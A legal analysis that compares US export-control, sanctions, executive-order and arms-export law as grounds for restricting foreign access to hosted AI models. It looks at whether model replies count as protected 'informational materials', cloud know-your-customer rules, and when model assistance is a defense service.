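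OFAC's *What activities are considered prohibited “IT support services” and “cloud-based services”* expressly includes software as a service in the ban on cloud-based services to Russia. An American company may sell a Russian company a subscription to cloud-based health records, but not to cloud-based resource planning software. The ban depends on the customer's location, so it covers services to an American living in Moscow but not to a Russian living in Toronto. OFAC exempted services to Russian companies that Americans own or control, and services for software that Commerce has licensed for export to Russia.

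A general-purpose model doesn't fit either category well. If a Russian steelmaker used a model through an API to sort complaints, the provider would probably not be supplying enterprise management software. The provider would be supplying such software if it built the model into a hosted program for managing the steelmaker's inventory. OFAC could cover hosted AI models by adding them to the list, which for Russia would take only another short determination.

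OFAC described its ban on the online versions as complementing a BIS rule that restricted exports of copies of the same types of software. This division fits BIS's old view that using software on an American server does not export it. But it doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power to restrict the online versions, since the government may have found sanctions more convenient.

The June order would have been much harder to issue as a sanction. A ban on Canadian users would have needed an executive order, and the President would have had to tell Congress why Canada was involved. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that OFAC has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. That fairly describes OFAC's practice, but IEEPA lets the President act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise," which seems broad enough to cover an order to one company. OFAC can also put a foreign customer on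 its sanctions list, which generally bars American companies from serving that customer. This would be the ordinary way to cut off a known front company for the GRU.

The government would also lose the protection from ordinary judicial review that Congress provided in ECRA but not in IEEPA. A judge could therefore decide independently what IEEPA means, as judges did when President Trump tried to use it against TikTok in 2020.

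### Are a model's replies "informational materials"?

Those TikTok cases depended on a limit in IEEPA that Congress has not put in ECRA. In 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, Congress barred the President from using IEEPA to restrict informational materials. Congress widened this exception, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1994. The President may not use IEEPA to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly," the export of "any information or informational materials," in any format and whether commercial or not. Congress gave examples, including films, posters, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds, but did not limit the exception to them.

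The exception restricts only the President's powers under IEEPA, so it would not invalidate a letter based on ECRA. Legion LegalTech nevertheless raised the exception in its lawsuit over the June order. According to the Harvard essay, both Fable 5 and its outputs are arguably informational materials.

The argument for protecting a model's replies begins with the word "any." A lawyer in Toronto who asks a model to explain a statute is plainly getting information. According to a conference report that the court quoted in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Congress wanted in 1994 to protect the flow of information "without regard to the type of information, its format, or means of transmission." TikTok creators brought that suit, and the judge found their short videos "expressive and informative," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok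 Ban* (2021). A page of legal explanation like the one the lawyer requested is at least as informative as a short video.

The government would answer that the provider is selling a service that creates information. Treasury's Iran regulations allow restrictions on materials "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction, and on services that help create them. A model's reply doesn't exist when the customer pays, or even when the customer sends the prompt. If the amendment protected all text written to order, it would also protect a consultant's report for a Russian oil company. OFAC has banned management consulting for Russia since 2022, and it is hard to believe that the ban fails whenever the consultant puts the advice in writing.

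But news wire subscribers also pay for stories that nobody has written yet, and Congress named news wire feeds in the statute. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to rely on Treasury's limit. He thought the limit went too far because it treated all such restrictions as lawful, whatever their purpose, though he accepted that many restrictions on marketing services probably are lawful.

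The government can distinguish a wire agency, which sends every subscriber the same story, from a model that writes for one customer. That distinction works well when the model summarizes a customer's contract, but less well when someone asks about the French Revolution, because the model would give anyone much the same answer. Computer code is harder to classify because customers often want to run it rather than learn from it.

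A court would also have to decide whether a ban on access "indirectly" regulates a model's replies. The two TikTok judges used different tests, as ASIL's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* explains. In *Marland*, Judge Wendy Beetlestone looked at the effect of the restrictions, which would have stopped users from exchanging videos. Under that test, banning foreign users from a model would be hard to defend, because it would stop all the model's replies to them.

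Nichols looked instead at what the government was trying to control. He relied on *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which a man wanted to visit Cuba to buy political posters. The D.C. Circuit upheld the travel restrictions that stopped him because the government's goals were to deprive Cuba of hard currency and make a political statement, not to keep out posters. The TikTok restrictions failed Nichols's test because officials had written that they wanted to stop Chinese propaganda and the flow of users' data to China.

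This test makes an economic sanction on Russia safer under the Berman Amendment than a cybersecurity ban on all foreigners, even though fear of cyberattacks prompted the June order. If the government bans a model because its replies could teach foreigners how to break into computers, it is openly trying to control information. If it bans the sale of AI services to Russia to weaken Russian industry, the lost replies look more like a side effect, as the posters did in *Walsh*.

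The amendment has an exception for some information that export law controls, which might let the President restrict a reply containing a controlled exploit. But Congress defined that exception by citing two sections of an older export statute that it repealed in 2018, in the same law that created ECRA. The government would argue that the exception now refers to ECRA's controls, and a challenger would argue that nothing falls under a repealed section. Under either reading, the exception would not let the government restrict a reply that export law doesn't control, such as a poem.

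IEEPA also protects any "personal communication" that does not transfer anything of value. Judge Nichols held that the value must pass between the people communicating, so TikTok's profit from carrying their messages didn't matter. An AI provider has a weaker claim to this exception because it writes the reply and the customer pays for it. A free chat service fits the exception better, though a conversation with a machine may not count as a personal communication.

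These are only preliminary injunction rulings by two trial judges, and President Biden withdrew the TikTok order in 2021 before an appeals court could rule. For ordinary written answers, the challengers' reading seems better, but the government has a reasonable case for treating custom work and code execution as services.

### Two executive orders on technology and cloud services

President Trump issued Executive Order 13873 in May 2019 to deal with risky foreign technology. It lets Commerce prohibit or impose conditions on transactions in information and communications technology or services. In an earlier opinion in the TikTok case, Nichols (2020) quoted the order's concern with the "acquisition or use in the United States" of technology that foreign adversaries supply. In 2024, Commerce used its authority under the order to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software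 to Americans.

Commerce could use the same authority to stop Americans from using a hosted model that a Chinese company runs. It could not easily use that authority to stop a Canadian from using Fable 5, because the provider is American and the customer is abroad. According to the Harvard essay, the order also requires officials to decide which countries or persons are foreign adversaries. The government could point out that the emergency behind the order concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American systems, which a model that can hack might help them do. That might support a new order about outbound access, but the existing order was not written for that purpose.

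Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021, does cover foreign customers' access to American cloud services. It directs Commerce to write rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities. Commerce could also use two "special measures" to restrict or close accounts. One would apply to a foreign person with a pattern of using American IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or of reselling it for that purpose. The other would apply to people in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people use or resell it that way.

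Commerce proposed the rules on January 29, 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers would have to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, then verify the identities of foreign customers and of the people who own or control them. Commerce would investigate before imposing a special measure.

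An ordinary model API probably falls outside the proposal. Commerce defined IaaS as a service on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined," whereas an API customer uses a model that the provider has chosen. An AI service that also gives customers a machine to run their own programs would fit the definition better. Providers can't be sure where the line is, because Commerce said the definition would include content delivery networks and domain name resolution, which don't obviously let customers run their own software. i2Coalition (2024), an internet industry group, complained about this breadth and warned that companies would probably have to collect and keep information from every American customer to find out who was foreign.

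That burden is real, but Anthropic cut off its American users in June because it lacked that information. If a similar rule had covered hosted models, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving them.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed. Part of the proposal would have made providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. That requirement relied on a 2023 executive order on AI that Trump revoked in January 2025. The U.S. Congress' *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), a House draft bill from January 2026, would require identity checks by statute. This suggests its drafters did not expect Commerce to finish the rule soon.

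### When help from a model is a defense service

The State Department's arms export rules explicitly control services. Under the eCFR's *Defense service*, a company needs approval to give foreign persons "assistance (including training)" in designing, making, repairing, operating or using a defense article, meaning an item on the US Munitions List. Military training of foreign forces also counts as a defense service. The rules apply whether the foreign person is in the United States or abroad, even if no article moves.

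A provider would clearly come under these rules if it tuned a model to help a foreign air force maintain its fighter jets and sold that air force access. Suppose instead that a Canadian engineer with an ordinary account asks how to stop a guided missile's fins from vibrating, and the model works out a solution. The reply is assistance with a defense article, and the State Department's rules can apply even if the assistance uses only public information. It is less clear that the provider has furnished that assistance when an automated system answers a stranger. A bookseller doesn't furnish a defense service just by selling an engineer a textbook, but a model, unlike a textbook, composes an answer to the engineer's particular problem.

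The State Department could go further by putting a model such as Mythos 5 on the Munitions List. Running the model for a foreigner would then arguably be assistance in the "use" of a defense article. This might be the most direct way to restrict access for every foreign person, and Congress has barred courts from reviewing decisions to designate defense articles. But the State Department looks for a "critical military or intelligence advantage" when adding items to the list. Mythos 5's offensive abilities might meet that standard, but Fable 5 would be a poor fit because it is a product for the general public.

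On July 29, 2024, the State Department (2024) proposed to regulate some assistance that doesn't involve a defense article. Companies would have needed approval to support a foreign government's intelligence activities for compensation, including by "providing analysis." They would probably have needed it to supply a model that sorted intercepted messages for a foreign spy agency, even an ally's. The proposal would have exempted information technology for ordinary business activities, including software as a service, so the same agency could have used a model for its payroll without that approval. BIS's companion proposal under its US-person power would have covered such ordinary support for some countries' agencies.

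The State Department also proposed that "training or consulting" include giving foreigners the tools to train themselves, which could cover a model that teaches soldiers tactics. The law firm ArentFox Schiff objected that this was "reading a whole lot into the word 'consulting.'" The regulations still had the old definition in June 2026, so the proposal was not in force when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

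### How the laws compare

The table treats ECRA's two powers separately, because only one of them depends on an item.

| Law | What triggers it | Does it reach a service? | Whom it can cover | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA, export power | An item leaves the country, moves abroad or is released | Only through items the service sends or uses | Recipients abroad, and foreign persons in the US | A hosted model stays on the server |
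| ECRA, US-person power | Support for listed weapons, projects or foreign services | Yes | Customers linked to a listed activity | Most users have no such link |
| IEEPA sanctions | A declared emergency and a foreign interest in property | Yes | Foreign countries and their nationals, wherever they are | The Berman Amendment |
| Executive Order 13873 | Risky technology or services from a foreign adversary | Yes, when Americans use it | Foreign suppliers and their American customers | Not written for outbound access |
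| Executive Order 13984 | Foreign use of American cloud infrastructure | Yes, but only IaaS | Foreign cloud customers | No final rule, and an API is probably not IaaS |
| State Department arms rules | Help with a defense article, or military training | Yes, by name | Foreign persons anywhere | Most uses have nothing to do with weapons |
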